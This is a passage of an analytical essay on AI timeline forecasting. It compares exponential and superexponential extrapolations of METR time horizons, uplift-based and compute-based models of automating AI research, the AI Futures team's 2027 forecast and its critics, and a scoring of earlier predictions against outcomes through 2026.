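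### Will the doublings themselves get shorter?

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect growth to be *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Infinitely many doublings then take 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite three years from now.

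| Horizon | Constant 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 22 months | 17 months |
| 125 working years | 47 months | 27 months |
| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

Over four doublings, the two curves differ by only two months. The best horizons have risen by fewer than five doublings since March 2025, and each has a wide confidence interval, so it is hard to tell the curves apart. Jonas Moss reanalysed the data and found that they are insufficient to distinguish between different growth curves. The choice of curve therefore rests on argument, and this includes the choice to draw a straight line on METR's chart.

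In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, reported that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to about 2050, and that there was little data on its value.

One argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that could do everything people can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Kwa called this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when that change begins, and it is consistent with growth staying exponential until 2035.

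Cotra's point about dividing long projects also supports this conclusion. If a two-year project needs few skills that a one-year project doesn't, later doublings should be easier than earlier ones.

A third argument is that AI speeds up its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes this loop in three stages. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, the added labour raises total research effort, and the added effort produces a more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen the first stage considerably, since a moderate gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have brought a large gain in labour.

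The middle stage may fail, because labour is only one input. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that the shortage could still come later. He also thinks some new methods may appear only when companies train larger models, and extra labour can't replace that training. He calls the overall evidence for a self-accelerating loop moderate, but he thinks it's clear that full automation of AI research is now closer than he had thought.

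The recent fast growth might also have a temporary cause. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets, but they can't keep multiplying it once it takes up much of the total. If that expansion caused the fast growth, the 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen even without other obstacles. The 2026 results don't show this slowdown yet.

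### Forecasting with uplift instead of hours

Because of these problems, the AI Futures team now prefers to forecast from coding uplift. An uplift of 20 means AI makes a company's software engineers 20 times as fast. Uplift is easier to connect with replacing those engineers than a time horizon is. The team also added a method based on AI companies' revenue.

In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 removes the work people would have done anyway. In August, Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

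The estimate of today's uplift is a weak point in this method. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on METR's trial with developers, while employees at Anthropic had estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Using uplift as the unit narrows disagreement about the forecast's endpoint but leaves a large disagreement about today's value, which better trials could settle.

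METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately leaves out time horizons. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, cutting 33 parameters to eight. Two equations describe it:

growth of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People do only the remaining tasks, so when AI has automated half the tasks, human labour on each of the others doubles. This is the bottleneck formula with infinitely fast AI. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power contribute, and *β* sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

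In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and *E* is the combined level of computing and efficiency at which AI automates half the tasks. *v* sets how quickly further gains automate the rest. Because the curve never reaches 1, people always do some of the work.

Human comparison enters through *f*. Kwa guessed that AI had automated 25–50% of AI research in January 2026, which under his assumptions means an uplift between 1.33 and 2. He also guessed *v*, partly by asking colleagues. A rough calculation shows how much depends on these two guesses. If software efficiency kept growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, as he assumed for 2026, their product would grow 13-fold a year. The time from January 2026 to 99% automation would then be:

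| Speed of automation (*v*) | Starting at 50% automated | Starting at 25% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest in Kwa's range | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Middle (1/*v* = 2.85) | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Slowest | 7.5 years | 9.3 years |

The full model lets growth speed up as AI does more of the research, and slow down as companies run out of room to expand. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa didn't put much weight on the exact date, but thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

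He also made assumptions that favour later dates, including that AI never fully automates the last tasks. The model therefore gives some support to dates in the early 2030s even if you distrust METR's hours. It still depends on how well tests predict real work, because someone has to estimate what share of a researcher's job AI has automated.

### The new forecasts for 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures team moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They defined this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before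 2028. Less than three months before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

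| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |

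None of the simple extrapolations uses time horizons, but they still rely on human comparisons. In the median run behind the first row, AI's research taste already matches a median researcher's in September 2026. The last row depends on people's estimates of how much faster AI makes them, and the team says these estimates may be too high.

The rough agreement between the rows is weaker support than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence and several rely on data from Anthropic. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also made the 1.7 figure conditional on METR being right, and METR had said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

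METR's plausible range for the total speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, which would have been far less surprising under the team's August model. When a model assigns a result a 4% probability and the measurement is this uncertain, the mismatch is partly a reason to doubt the measurement. The team also kept only the runs in which AI's contribution was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and got later dates.

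Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then changed his mind (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of faster progress, but had not ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

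He also worked out what large claims of uplift would imply. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up had reached 12 times in October, and he had earlier used 7 in his own calculation. If a team's speed rises roughly with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast speeds up the team as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, but he suspects its researchers would deny this.

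When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The question usefully makes a worker count concrete, because people have to say how much of their team they would give up. But the answer measures only the gain over a model that was already useful, and it comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher than these answers imply.

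His other objection is that even if AI takes over AI research, doing every other white-collar job may require data that companies can only collect slowly in the outside world. METR's report doesn't cover this last step, so it can't justify much confidence in the 35–65% forecast, whatever it shows about Anthropic.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, and by 5 March she thought her forecast was much too low. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite.

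METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast and far below her second, but it comes from new, harder tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, February's estimate of 12 hours would have grown to about 75 by late November, almost three times what METR reported. The difference could come partly from error in the very uncertain 12-hour estimate and partly from the change of tasks. Nobody can fairly score a forecast in hours if the tasks used to measure those hours change before the forecast date.

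The same problem affects a successful forecast by METR staff. In late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up to twelve of them answered an informal poll about the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours, provided METR still reported something comparable. The 27-hour figure falls between those thresholds. They also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, and that caution now looks sensible.

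*AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year. The best model at the end of 2025 had an 80% horizon of about half an hour, so the line was too high by a factor of seven or eight. The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, so the large error in hours amounted to a delay of some months.

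Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Uplift, meaning AI's contribution to the pace of research, had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. By November, the team calculated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Either uplift rose very fast in those nine months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

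Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

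| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | Benjamin Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

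Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. A forecaster who now averages doubling times of 3.6 and seven months is making the same compromise and could underestimate growth too.

However, not all cautious forecasts have failed. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the 80% horizon is now a quarter to a sixth of 27 hours, then even with the acceleration since that forecast, extrapolating from the latest doubling time puts the horizon at 167 hours, about a month of work, between April and June 2028, a few months after the deadline.

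### Do forecasts of checkable work apply to the rest of research?

Three of the four results in the table come from mathematics and software, fields where results are easy to check and where Epoch AI found the recent acceleration. Todd also noted that he and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So if a forecaster was too cautious about FrontierMath, that is only weak evidence that they are too cautious about automated research.

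Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

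Their claim about the chasm concerns growth rates, so it is a bigger problem for horizon forecasts than a fixed gap would be. Suppose the horizon is 2.7 hours on open-ended work and doubles every seven months, while the horizon on checkable work is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. In 22 months, the horizon on checkable work would reach a working year, and the horizon on open-ended work would be about 25 hours. The gap would have grown from tenfold to eightyfold, but METR's chart would not show this.

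Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The weak results fit his view, but one round can't show whether a gap is growing. METR also rated newer models better at designing evaluations than models from a year earlier, so open-ended ability is improving at some rate.

Redwood Research's estimates suggest that AI's horizon also differs between kinds of software work. On large tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the estimated horizon was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, though the author had expected a factor of only about four. On random tasks inside AI companies, the gap with METR's suite was small and fairly steady. If these estimates are right, AI's horizon is growing faster on the most checkable work than on other work.

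The outcome of automating research depends on how much of the job is checkable. If 40% of it isn't, and AI makes no progress on that part, the bottleneck formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. The date when AI can complete year-long programming tasks would then be a poor guide to when it can do without researchers. Doubling times measured on work that people have to judge would show how fast AI is improving at that part, but so far METR has published only a first round of such results.
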